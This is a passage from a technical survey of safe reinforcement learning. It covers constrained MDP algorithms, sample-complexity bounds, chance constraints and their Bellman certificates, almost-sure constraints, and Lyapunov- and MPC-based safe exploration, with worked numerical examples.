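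q·(d + w) + (1 − q)·(d − ξ/2) ≤ d,

and the largest such q is ξ/(ξ + 2w). With w = 0.5, a margin of 4 allows the best policy 80% of the time, but a margin of 0.1 allows it only 9% of the time.

When w is small, the mixture loses at most a fraction of about 2w/ξ of the best policy's reward, which can be as high as H. OptPess-LP never runs this mixture, but its bonus for uncertain actions must be large enough to make up for the loss, so the bonus contains the factor H/ξ. A larger bonus makes the agent choose unrewarding actions more often, so the regret contains the same factor. In SafeOpt, the distance between the seed's safety value and the threshold corresponds to the margin.

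### More optimism about the model

Liu and colleagues ran no experiments. When Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP, they found that it kept choosing the safe policy for long stretches, as one would expect from the figure of 219,000 episodes. Their own algorithm, DOPE (for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration"), keeps the pessimistic costs and the reward bonus but adds a second kind of optimism, planning with the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data rather than the estimated ones.

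A favourable model can underestimate a policy's cumulative cost. The pessimistic costs offset this by including a penalty for uncertain transitions that is at least as large as the error the favourable model can introduce, so any policy that passes the test is also within the budget under the true transitions.

DOPE also uses narrower intervals. For an estimated probability p̂, the interval extends about √(4p̂(1 − p̂)·L/N) to either side, plus a term proportional to 1/N, where L is a logarithm similar to Z. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 therefore get much narrower intervals, and the widths over a whole row add up to a multiple of √S instead of S. In the three-state environment, the square-root term vanishes because each action always has the same result. The safe policy can then pass DOPE's test after about 5,700 episodes if it takes the same path each time.

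| | OptPess-LP | DOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Main term of regret | (H³/ξ)·√(S³AK) | (H³/ξ)·S·√(AK) |
| Expected cost over budget during learning | Never, with high probability | Never, with high probability |
| Episodes until the regret bound says anything, three states | 12,150 | 4,050 |
| Episodes until the regret bound says anything, streaming | 11.6 million | 0.55 million |

The last two rows leave out constants and logarithms. They give the number of episodes after which the main term falls below H·K, the regret of an agent that earns no reward. The streaming environment is a simulated media player whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. In each of 10 steps, the agent chooses a fast or slow connection. It tries to keep the buffer from emptying and may use the fast connection up to 5 times per episode on average.

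Bura and colleagues ran each algorithm 20 times. DOPE's regret soon slowed to √K growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly in the streaming test. Neither went over the budget. OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm without pessimism, had the lowest regret in that test but went far over the budget. DOPE had somewhat lower regret with a safe policy closer to the limit, probably because a bolder policy also collects more reward while the agent waits, although the bound gets worse as the margin shrinks. The environments have only 3 and 21 states, so the tests show that the pessimistic approach can work on a small scale. Later work has improved DOPE's bound by a factor of √H and extended the approach to large state spaces.

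### When nobody knows a safe policy

An agent that knows a strictly safe policy exists, but not which policy it is, has to risk going over the budget. For this case, Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual, which adjusts a penalty on costs from one episode to the next. It estimates costs optimistically, and its pessimism comes from reducing the budget to d − εₖ, where εₖ shrinks as the number of episodes k grows.

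Its regret has the same main term as OptPess-LP's, and its total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues. But this total sums expected cost minus budget over all episodes, so safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. For example, one episode with an expected cost 10 over budget and ten episodes each 1 under budget give a total violation of zero.

The constant can also be enormous. In the three-state environment, with δ = 0.05, the reduction εₖ falls below half the safety margin only after about 36 million episodes. The proof allows a violation of up to H − d = 3 in each of them, for a total of more than 100 million. This worst-case limit doesn't predict the actual total, but it shows how much weaker a guarantee of bounded violation can be than a guarantee of zero violation. Knowing a single safe policy makes the stronger guarantee possible, as it did for SafeOpt.

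### How much data strict safety needs

The bounds so far are upper limits, which better algorithms might lower. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, study how much data any algorithm needs. Their learner can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action, and only its final policy has to be safe. That policy's reward must be within ε of the best. The policy may violate the constraint by up to ε in the relaxed version of the problem, but not at all in the strict version.

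Writing H for the effective horizon, the two versions need the following numbers of samples, up to logarithms:

- relaxed: SA·H³/ε²
- strict: SA·H⁵/(ε²ξ²)

Here ξ is the largest margin that any policy achieves. Learning with the relaxed constraint takes the same amount of data as learning in an MDP without a constraint. Strict safety takes (H/ξ)² times as much, which is 100 times as much when H = 100 and ξ = 10.

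The mixture argument explains the extra factor. To ensure it satisfies the constraint, the learner aims for a slightly stricter one. Tightening the constraint by Δ loses up to about (H/ξ)·Δ in reward, so a loss of at most ε requires Δ to be about εξ/H. The learner must then estimate values to within εξ/H instead of ε, and substituting εξ/H for ε in the relaxed formula gives the strict one. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid the factor in general.

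With a simulator, the learner can choose any state and action to sample next, much as it can choose any arm in a bandit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the setting without a simulator, where the agent has to reach each state by acting. For episodes of H steps, its algorithm needs SA·H³/ε² samples in the relaxed version and SA·H⁵/(ε²ξ²) in the strict one, again up to logarithms, and these match the lower bounds. For a finite CMDP with resets, then, losing free choice of the next state does not raise the order of the amount of data needed, but requiring strict safety does.

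The known bounds get worse as constraints are added. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), the relaxed bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints, and the strict bound grows with the cube of that number. Going from one constraint to three therefore multiplies the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict bound by 27. According to the paper, the cube may come from the method of proof, and a better analysis could remove it.

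### Large state spaces

All these numbers grow with S, and realistic problems have too many states to visit each one. Linear function approximation replaces the list of states with n known features of each state and action. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features, so data from one state give information about others, as with SafeOpt's kernel. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) conjectures that n² would replace SA in both lower bounds. The extra factor of (H/ξ)² for strict safety would remain.

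*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents the first algorithm to combine linear function approximation with zero violation in every episode, again in terms of expected totals. OptPess-LP is impractical in this setting because its linear program grows with the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs allowed violations and needed computing time of order K^H, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 episodes of 10 steps. Other earlier algorithms guaranteed safety at every step, which can be too strict. A drone, for instance, may briefly use a lot of power as long as its battery lasts the flight.

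Kitamura and colleagues score each action by its optimistic reward plus λ times its pessimistic safety value, and their policy is more likely to choose actions with higher scores. A small λ favours exploration and a large one favours safety. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range of λ to find a small value whose policy still passes the pessimistic safety test. If even the largest λ fails, the algorithm runs the known safe policy, which happens in at most about n³H⁴/ξ² episodes, times a logarithm of K.

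The paper first solves the same problem for a bandit, which makes it possible to see what the sequence of decisions adds:

- bandit: regret of order √(n³K)/ξ
- linear CMDP: regret of order √(n⁵H⁸K)/ξ

Both bounds also have a term proportional to 1/ξ² that hardly grows with K. The dependence on the safety margin therefore doesn't come from sequential decisions, since the bandit has it too. The CMDP bound adds a factor of n·H⁴, which is 100,000 for 10 features and 10 steps. With these values and a margin of 1, the CMDP bound isn't useful before about 100 billion episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

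It may be possible to improve this bound. A known lower bound for safe bandits implies that some regret of order 1/ξ² is unavoidable, but it doesn't contain the product of 1/ξ and √K. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can remove 1/ξ from the √K term. Their theorem also assumes a single constraint, known reward and safety functions, and features that describe the transitions exactly. Neural cost estimates in deep reinforcement learning have no such guarantee.

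### When the limit itself is unknown

Every algorithm so far requires a known limit, either a threshold h or a budget d. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) removes this requirement. Its examples are a self-driving car that enters a country with unfamiliar traffic laws and a clinical trial of a drug whose safe dose is still unknown. In its model, the total of a safety signal must reach a threshold, and the agent sees only noisy samples of that threshold in the states it visits.

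Their algorithm, SPOT, averages the samples from a window of recent episodes. The window lengthens as learning continues, so the agent can respond to changes without discarding too much data. After N visits within the window, the estimate has an error of at most

√(4H²·ln(mSAHT/δ)/N),

where m is the number of constraints and T the number of episodes. With one constraint, 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, this is about 8.4 after 100 visits, on a scale that ends at 10. After 10,000 visits it is still about 0.8. A pessimistic version of SPOT adds this amount to the estimated threshold, and an optimistic version subtracts it. Pessimism reduces violations but can increase regret.

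Zuo and He prove that both the regret and the total violation grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore approaches zero, but the total may grow without limit, and safe episodes can again cancel out unsafe ones. The theory assumes that some policy meets even the pessimistic thresholds with some margin, but the agent doesn't need to know one. Unlike SafeOpt, SPOT doesn't need to be given the threshold or a safe seed, but its guarantee doesn't rule out unsafe policies during learning.

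## From safety at each step to safety over a whole trajectory

The budget in a CMDP limits only the average cost of an episode. Suppose that under one policy, 1% of episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, while under a second policy every episode costs 1. Both policies have an expected cost of 1, so a CMDP treats them as equally safe. If a cost of 100 means losing the robot, most engineers would consider the second policy safer. To distinguish the two policies, a constraint has to limit the probability of a high-cost episode.

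SafeOpt's theorem also limits a probability, but of a different event.

### Two probabilities of failure

In SafeOpt, δ is the probability that at least one confidence interval is wrong in any round.

In an MDP with random transitions, a trajectory can fail even if the agent knows the environment perfectly. Suppose a drone's safest route has a 1% chance that a gust pushes it into a wall. More data can make the agent more certain of the 1% figure but can't lower it. The risk is aleatoric, and the drone faces it on every flight.

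A guarantee for learning in a random MDP therefore needs two numbers, δ and α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the data lead to a policy that fails on any given trajectory with probability at most α. If α = 0.01, a successfully learned policy can still crash ten times in a thousand flights on average.

A small failure probability at each step can add up to a large one over a trajectory. If the probability is 0.001 per step, the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of the separate failures, gives 1 over 1,000 steps and so guarantees nothing. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.632. Dividing a 5% limit for the whole trajectory evenly among the steps leaves 0.00005 per step. If each trajectory uses its full 5%, 50 of every 1,000 episodes are still expected to include a failure. To hold the chance of any failure in all 1,000 episodes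 to 5%, the same division would leave 0.00000005 per step.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) note in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that, under mild assumptions about the dynamics, the probability of staying safe over an infinite trajectory is zero. This is one reason why controllers that run indefinitely often limit the risk at each step instead.

### Limiting the risk of a whole trajectory

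Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint. The one that covers a whole trajectory of H steps is the joint chance constraint:

P(sₕ is unsafe for at least one step h) ≤ α.

A version for cumulative costs limits the probability that the total exceeds a budget, P(Σ c(sₕ, aₕ) > d) ≤ α.

Both are harder to work with than an expected cost, because the probability of at least one failure isn't a sum over steps. The survey describes how Ono and colleagues got around this in 2015 with Boole's inequality, another name for the union bound:

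P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σₕ P(sₕ is unsafe) = expected number of unsafe steps.

The joint constraint holds if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most α. That number is an expected cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, so any CMDP algorithm can handle it. For instance, OptPess-LP could enforce a 5% limit on failed trajectories throughout learning with a budget of 0.05.

The approximation never underestimates the risk, but it can be far too strict, because it counts every step the agent spends in an unsafe state. For example, a policy with a 1% chance of falling into an unsafe pit and staying there for ten steps fails on 1% of its trajectories, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, twice what a 5% limit would allow. The approximation can also rank policies in the wrong order. In an example from Schmid and colleagues, one policy has a 10% chance of being unsafe for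 all three steps of a task, and another has a 20% chance of being unsafe at the last step only. The sums are 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the second policy look safer although it fails twice as often.

When failures are rare, brief and independent, the sum of the per-step risks is only slightly higher than the risk of any failure over the whole trajectory. For example, a thousand independent steps with a risk of 0.00005 each have a 4.9% chance of at least one failure, and the sum gives a bound of 5%.

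*Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated driving task in which a car had to stay at least 2 metres behind another for 80 steps with 90% probability. A learning method based on Boole's inequality kept the gap 99.72% of the time and earned a reward of 31.84. The paper's own method, which estimates the joint probability from simulated trajectories and stops pushing for safety once the estimate reaches the requirement, kept the gap 90.28% of the time and earned 50.17. However, it also used a model of the cars' motion, which the first method lacked. A conventional controller that had such a model and relied on Boole's inequality was safe 99.41% of the time and earned 43.50, so the inequality probably explains only part of the difference.

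Schmid and colleagues later made a cleaner comparison by computing policies for known dynamics, so the results did not depend on a learning method. Their simulated vehicle had to cross an area whose lowest-cost states were unsafe. At a required safety of 60%, the approach of Ono and colleagues had a cost of 5,822, while the exact solution had a cost of 4,122. At 10%, the costs were 4,113 and 1,522. The gap narrows as the requirement approaches certainty, provided that near-certain safety is achievable. In another test, a fishery had to keep its stock above a critical level for 100 time steps with a probability of 75%. The exact method found such a policy, but under Boole's inequality the problem appeared to have no solution.

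### Why the agent has to remember

The exact solution requires a change to the MDP itself. In an ordinary MDP, the best action depends only on the current state and the time left, and a Bellman recursion finds it. The recursion starts at the last step and works backwards:

V(s, h) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′, h + 1) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and V(s, h) is the highest expected reward still available from state s at step h. Past rewards don't appear, since nothing the agent does now can change them.

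Under a limit on the probability of exceeding a budget, the past does matter. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 1 and otherwise incurs none, and two agents in the same state have three steps left. The first agent has 1 left in its budget, and the second has 0. The first exceeds its budget only if at least two of the three steps incur a cost, which has a probability of 2.8%. The second exceeds its budget if any of them does, which has a probability of 27.1%. A policy that depends only on the state would have to treat both agents the same way.

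Adding the remaining budget b to the state solves this. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability that a policy's budget runs out before the end. Then

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1),

where a is the policy's action. At the last step, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. In the example, the 2.8% comes from two simpler cases: 0.9 times the risk with a budget of 1 and two steps left, plus 0.1 times the risk with no budget and two steps left. This is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028. If the constraint discounts later costs by a factor γ, the remaining budget becomes (b − c)/γ after each step, as Wachi and colleagues explain.

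When the constraint is only to avoid unsafe states, one bit of memory is enough to record whether a trajectory has stayed safe. Schmid and colleagues add a variable that starts at 1, drops to 0 when the system first enters an unsafe state, and stays there. Their algorithm gives the policy a bonus λ for finishing with the variable still at 1, solves the resulting MDP, and then raises or lowers λ until the probability of staying safe meets the requirement.

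Often no single policy meets the safety constraint exactly, and the optimal solution picks between two policies at random before the start. If one is safe with a probability of 95% and the other with 80%, choosing the first two thirds of the time gives 90% overall. This mixture satisfies a 90% constraint, but once the second policy has been drawn, the probability of safety is only 80%, which an engineer might not accept.

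### Controllers that give up

When a safety constraint allows some trajectories to fail, an optimizer can lower its cost by ignoring safety on trajectories that have already failed. In tests by Schmid and colleagues in 2023, the controller aimed for safety only until the vehicle entered the unsafe area. After that, further violations did not count against the constraint, so the controller took the lowest-cost route, even straight through the unsafe area. Two controllers had the same 90% safety, but the one that ignored the area after a first violation had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for the other.

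*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) shows that a controller may also choose actions that lead to failure from the start. A simulated delivery robot had 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle, and had to succeed with a probability of 60% while moving as little as possible. Missing the target or hitting an obstacle counted as failure. On the simplest map, the standard controller's failed runs had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its successful runs. In most of the failed runs, the robot avoided the trip by staying near the start. When it did go, it took a long, careful route.

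A smaller example shows why this is optimal. Suppose one action has cost 0 and always fails, while the other has cost 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks each action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5. Always choosing the second action would double both the probability of success and the expected cost.

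Schmid and colleagues propose to minimize only the cost of successful trajectories, since the battery use of a crashed quadcopter doesn't matter. If the objective simply ignored the cost of failures, a controller could lower its total by making a high-cost run fail. Their formulation therefore lets the controller leave high-cost runs out of both the cost and the count of successes, as long as the remaining successes still meet the requirement, so crashing those runs brings no benefit. The state has to include the cost so far, and with 2,500 positions and 225 cost levels, the problem has 562,500 states.

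| Map | Standard, failed runs | Standard, successful runs | New method, failed runs | New method, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

The table gives average costs over 1,000 simulated runs. Under the new method, robots that fail do so while trying to get through, so failed runs have higher costs, which raises the overall average. The savings on successful runs range from 1% on the simplest map to 24% on the one with scattered round obstacles. Whether this is an improvement depends on the application. If a failure is harmless and only the total cost matters, the standard controller works as designed.

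SafeOpt can't exploit its allowed failure probability in this way, because it can't detect when its confidence intervals are wrong and so can't plan around those failures. If a constraint instead permits some rate of aleatoric failure, a good optimizer will fail up to that rate wherever failing gives a higher return than avoiding failure.

### Bellman distributional certificates

The calculations so far assume known transition probabilities. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) shows how to learn them and still guarantee a limit on the probability that the discounted total cost over an infinite trajectory exceeds a budget d.

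The method first makes the problem finite. It cuts the trajectory off once the remaining costs can add up to at most a small allowance, subtracts that allowance from the budget, and rounds the budget down and every cost up. These approximations all make the policy look less safe than it is. With γ = 0.9 and a target accuracy of 0.1 for the reward, the prescribed rounding uses at most about 0.075 of the budget. A policy whose total cost often falls just below d can still fail the rounded test, even if the agent knows the transitions perfectly.

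Next, the learner draws n next states for every state and action. The observed frequencies form an estimated row P̂, and around it the method builds a confidence set of all rows p with

KL(P̂ ‖ p) ≤ [ (D − 1)·log(n + 1) + log(SA/δ) ] / n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from the observed frequencies. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest number of different states that can follow any one action. The learner must know D beforehand. The set includes rows that give some probability to next states missing from the sample, so it still accounts for a rare trap that never came up.

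The certificate is the budget recursion with the worst row in the set at every step:

q̄(s, b, h) = max Σ p(s′)·q̄(s′, b′, h + 1),

where the maximum is over all rows p in the confidence set for s and the policy's action, and b′ is the rounded budget after that action. The result is a pessimistic estimate of the violation probability. In the earlier example, suppose the data can't rule out a 15% chance of a costly step. The risk with a budget of 1 and three steps left then rises from 2.8% to 6.1%, and the policy would fail a 5% limit that it actually meets.

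The safety proof follows SafeOpt's pattern. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true row lies in its confidence set. Working backwards from the last step, taking the worst row can then only overstate the risk, so

true violation probability ≤ rounded violation probability ≤ q̄ ≤ α.

The probability δ covers the confidence sets, and the probability α covers the randomness that remains when those sets are correct.

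Lu and Yi emphasize that the same set of rows serves every time step, budget level and policy. The learner can therefore look at the data, choose any policy that passes and still rely on the certificate. Estimating each policy's violation probability separately would require all the estimates to hold at once, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

### How accurate the certificate is

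The pessimism grows more slowly with the horizon H than a sum of per-step errors does. Let κ be the limit on the divergence of each row. Divergences add up along a trajectory, so the total over H steps is at most Hκ. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in the probability of any event to √(Hκ/2). Converting each row's divergence to a probability error before adding would give H·√(κ/2), which is ten times as large for H = 100.

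The certificate can overstate the rounded risk by at most twice this amount. With 1,000 state-action pairs, D = 2, δ = 0.05 and a cut-off after 100 steps, a million samples per pair could leave an overstatement of up to 6.9 percentage points, which is too large for the certificate to be useful with a 5% limit. Ten million samples per pair, or ten billion in total, reduce the maximum to 2.3 points, so any policy with a rounded risk below 2.7% is certain to pass. These figures are worst cases, and the certificate may be much tighter in a particular environment.

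Lu and Yi also determine how the amount of data must grow. Let H now stand for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), ε for the permitted loss of reward and ρ for a safety margin measured in probability. If D is fixed, then up to constants and logarithms their algorithm needs

SA·(H³/ε² + H/ρ²)

samples to return a policy that satisfies the original constraint. The policy's reward is within ε of the best policy that has a rounded violation probability of at most α − ρ. With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, both terms in the brackets are 100,000. Halving the margin quadruples the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

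They prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better on this class of problems. The first term accounts for the samples needed to learn in an unconstrained MDP, and the second for the extra samples needed to certify a probability close to its limit. By contrast, the strict CMDP bound of Vaswani and colleagues multiplies H⁵/ε² by 1/ξ², but Lu and Yi caution that the margins ρ and ξ measure different things, so the two bounds can't be compared directly.

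A chance constraint doesn't necessarily need more data than an expected-cost constraint, but optimizing under it is harder. Finding the best deterministic policy under a chance constraint is NP-hard even with known transitions, and the theorem assumes a planner that can do it. The upper bound also grows in proportion to D. If every state could follow every other, D would equal the number of states, S, and the bound would grow with S².

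In a test on a standard model of a 14-node power network, a controller decided when to charge and discharge a battery, and had to keep the probability of too much overload on the lines at or below 15%. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in all 60.

The comparison method limited the expected cost to 0.15·d. This also guarantees the 15% limit, because if the total exceeded d in more than 15% of cases, the average would exceed 0.15·d. The method returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples. With a million, its reward was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the best policy. Even perfect knowledge would not have closed that gap, because the expected-cost condition rules out the best policy. The gap was only about 0.2% of the reward, so the certificate's main advantage in this network was that it needed much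 less data.

### Learning from a simulator

Lu and Yi's theorem guarantees the safety of only the final policy. The learner samples from a simulator that it can query at will, and it tries every action in every state equally often, including those that lead straight to an overload. On a real power network, sampling this way would cause the failures that the constraint is meant to prevent. If no policy passes the test, the algorithm safely returns "unresolved", but only after it has taken the samples.

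The second algorithm improves a policy from sampled trajectories without estimating transitions, then tests the finished policy on fresh trajectories. With one constraint, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the test takes about 74,000 trajectories. A policy that fails 5% of the time would fail on about 3,700 of them. On a physical system, checking a chance constraint by trial can therefore do more harm than a single careful deployment.

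Boole's inequality allows the use of OptPess-LP, which can keep the agent safe during learning, but the agent may have to wait a long time before trying anything new. The safety margin can't exceed the budget, which is now 0.05. With three states, two actions and ten steps, Liu and colleagues' bound on this wait is over 200 million episodes, even without constants and logarithms.

A learner could in principle start from a known safe policy and apply the Bellman certificate to data from policies that have already passed it. Lu and Yi don't prove anything about this case. Their intervals assume a fixed number of independent samples for every action, but a cautious agent would have few or none for the actions it most needs to know about. The worst row for an untried action may lead directly to failure.

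### Constraints that allow no failures

The difference between steps and trajectories disappears when the permitted probability of failure is zero. An almost-sure constraint requires

P(Σ c(sₕ, aₕ) ≤ d) = 1.

Wachi and colleagues show that keeping the total cost within d with probability 1 is the same as requiring, at every step, that the cost stay within the remaining budget with probability 1. Costs are never negative, so the total exceeds d exactly when some step costs more than the remaining budget. If each of these finitely many events has probability zero, so does their union. Boole's inequality, which is very loose at 60% safety, is therefore exact here. An agent can then enforce the constraint one action at a time, as SafeMDP does, and an optimizer has no allowed probability of violation to exploit.

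SafeMDP could work this way because each move had only one possible result. With random transitions, the approach works only if some action rules out failure completely. If a disturbance follows a normal distribution, as in the robot simulations above, any displacement is possible, and often no policy can rule out failure.

Learning which actions qualify is a separate problem. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) first studies it in a bandit where each arm causes damage with a fixed, unknown probability. The learner has no known safe arm to start from and can't use similarity between arms to infer which are safe. It discards each arm the first time that arm causes damage. An arm that can't cause damage is therefore never discarded, and one with a damage probability of 1% lasts 100 pulls on average.

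Suppose there are ten arms, and three of them cause damage on 1% of pulls. A learner that picks at random among the remaining arms takes about 1,580 pulls on average to find all three. It pulls unsafe arms at most 300 times on average and suffers damage three times. Castellano and colleagues describe unsafe events during training as unavoidable in this approach. SafeOpt avoids them because its seed and the smoothness of g let it tell whether an input is safe before trying it.

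The method also extends to Markov decision processes, where damage can appear several steps after the action that caused it. The algorithm learns which actions can lead to damage separately from learning about reward, and it identifies all of them in a finite expected number of steps. The longer the delay between an action and its damage, the more the learner has to trade off detecting unsafe actions against limiting its exposure to damage.

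In both cases, the learner eventually discards everything unsafe but can't tell when it has finished, unless it knows a minimum probability of damage for unsafe actions. An arm that has caused no damage in 1,000 pulls may be perfectly safe, but that record is also consistent with a damage probability of up to about 0.3%.

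## Predicting several steps ahead in continuous systems

Most of the methods for MDPs so far need a finite list of states. A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. The learner has to infer how the system moves from similar states and actions, much as SafeOpt infers safety from neighbouring inputs. The unknown function is now the dynamics f in

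xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ),

where xₜ is the state and uₜ the action. The constraints are usually known: the engineer knows where the walls are, but not exactly how the robot will move. The learner can fit a Gaussian process to each component of f, and with wide enough intervals this gives a calibrated model of a single step.

SafeOpt would need nothing more, because it evaluates g once per round. But a robot has to check before moving whether it can still stop several steps later, so it must feed each uncertain prediction into the next.

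### How a small model error grows

Suppose the one-step prediction is never off by more than e, and one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most L. The error after each step is then at most L times the previous error plus e, which adds up over h steps to

e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With L = 1.2 and e = 0.01, the error is 0.074 after 5 steps and 1.87 after 20. A robot one metre from a wall could rely on the 5-step prediction but not the 20-step one. Halving e halves both errors, but at L = 1.2 this extends the usable horizon by only about four steps. With L = 1, the error after 20 steps is 0.20, and with L = 0.8 it never exceeds 0.05.

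The error can equal the bound at every step, for example when the true system follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2·xₜ + 0.01 and the model leaves out the 0.01.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) compares its own bound, which grows exponentially with the horizon when L is above 1, with a regret bound by Kakade and colleagues (2020) that grows polynomially. The polynomial bound assumes Gaussian noise, which can mask small model errors. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a model error of 0.01 changes the distribution of the next state by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.005. The error in the probability of any event over 20 steps is then at most 22 percentage points, whatever L is, by the argument behind Lu and Yi's certificate.

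That is still too much for a 5% limit on failures, and with a tenth of the noise the same calculation gives no useful limit. Kakade and colleagues also assume that the second moment of the cost stays bounded under the worst policy. According to Prajapat and colleagues, in a linear system with quadratic costs this requires a stabilizing policy, which corresponds to L < 1. Their bound is polynomial in that case too.

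Safe learning methods avoid this growth mainly by checking single steps at many states, or by predicting only a few steps and requiring the last one to end in a safe state.

### Certifying a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, check single steps with a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a valley. Suppose that in the region where v is at most c, a policy lowers v from every state except the target. A system that starts in this region then never leaves it and converges to the target. Control engineers call this a region of attraction.

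The learner can't predict the next state exactly, so it requires an upper bound on v at the next state to be lower than v at the current one. Because it can test only a grid of states, the upper bound must be lower by more than a margin that accounts for the states in between. Suppose v = 1 at a grid point, the model predicts v = 0.8 at the next state, and uncertainty about f could add 0.1. If the margin is 0.05, the point passes because the upper bound of 0.9 is below 0.95. If uncertainty could add 0.2, the upper bound would be 1 and the point would fail.

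Each round of the practical algorithm has four steps:

1. Adjust the policy to lower its predicted cost, with a penalty where v might not fall.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in the region passes the test.
3. List the pairs of a state in the region and an action whose next state, in the worst case, still lies in the region.
4. Use the current policy to drive towards the listed pair with the widest interval, try the action there and update the model.

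An exploratory action may therefore raise v, as long as the system stays in the region. The current policy then brings it back towards the target. This replaces SafeMDP's returnability test, and the learner doesn't have to plan a separate return path for each state.

In return, the user has to supply a Lyapunov function v and a policy that is stable in some small region around the target. A mechanical system's energy is often a good choice of v. The learner also needs Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy, and a bound on the RKHS norm of the model error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region then always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no exploratory action takes the system out of it. An idealized version of the algorithm is also guaranteed to certify everything that a learner with nearly perfect knowledge could certify using the same v, but the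 practical version keeps only the safety guarantee.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to stop it falling once it tilts past a certain angle. Their prior model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units and more than a thousand parameters, compared with at most four in the tests that treated each policy as a bandit arm. The method can handle this many parameters because the Gaussian process models only the pendulum's motion, which depends on its angle, speed and torque. However, the team fixed the confidence multiplier at 2, which they describe as giving a guarantee for each state separately rather than for all states together.

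The grid is a limitation because its size grows quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable ranges from −1 to 1 and every state must lie within 0.01 of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each variable. The grid then needs 40,000 points for a pendulum with two variables and about 5 × 10¹⁶ for a drone with six. *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels* (2020) uses algebra instead, proving that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It also constructs the Lyapunov function along with the policy. But its guarantee holds for functions drawn at random from the Gaussian process, not for every fixed system that meets a norm bound.

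Berkenkamp and colleagues' method doesn't explicitly require a reset before each measurement, since the current policy is supposed to drive the system to the chosen state. But the exploration theorem assumes the system can reach any state in the region, and a policy that always heads for the target may never pass through the state the learner wants to test. Resetting to arbitrary states would solve this problem. Without these resets, the system stays safe, but the learner may not explore everything.

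### Planning a way back to a safe set

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use it in an algorithm called SafeMPC, which keeps a way back to a known safe set at all times:

1. Starting from the current state, compute a region for each of the next T steps that is certain to contain the true state if the model's intervals are correct.
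2. Find a plan for which all these regions satisfy the constraints and the last one lies entirely inside the safe set.
3. Carry out the plan's first action.
4. Try to find a new plan. If this fails, carry out the next action of the old plan, and switch to the fallback policy once the plan is finished.

The regions are ellipsoids, which in one dimension are just intervals. Suppose the prior model is linear with slope a, and its unknown error changes at a rate of at most L_g. Then an interval that extends r to either side of its centre grows in one step to

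r′ = (|a| + L_g)·r + β·σ,

where β·σ is the model's uncertainty at the centre. With a = 1, L_g = 0.2 and β·σ = 0.01, this is the same growth as in the earlier example. If the safe set extends 0.1 to either side of the point where the plan ends, a plan can have at most six steps. A nonlinear prior model adds a term proportional to r².

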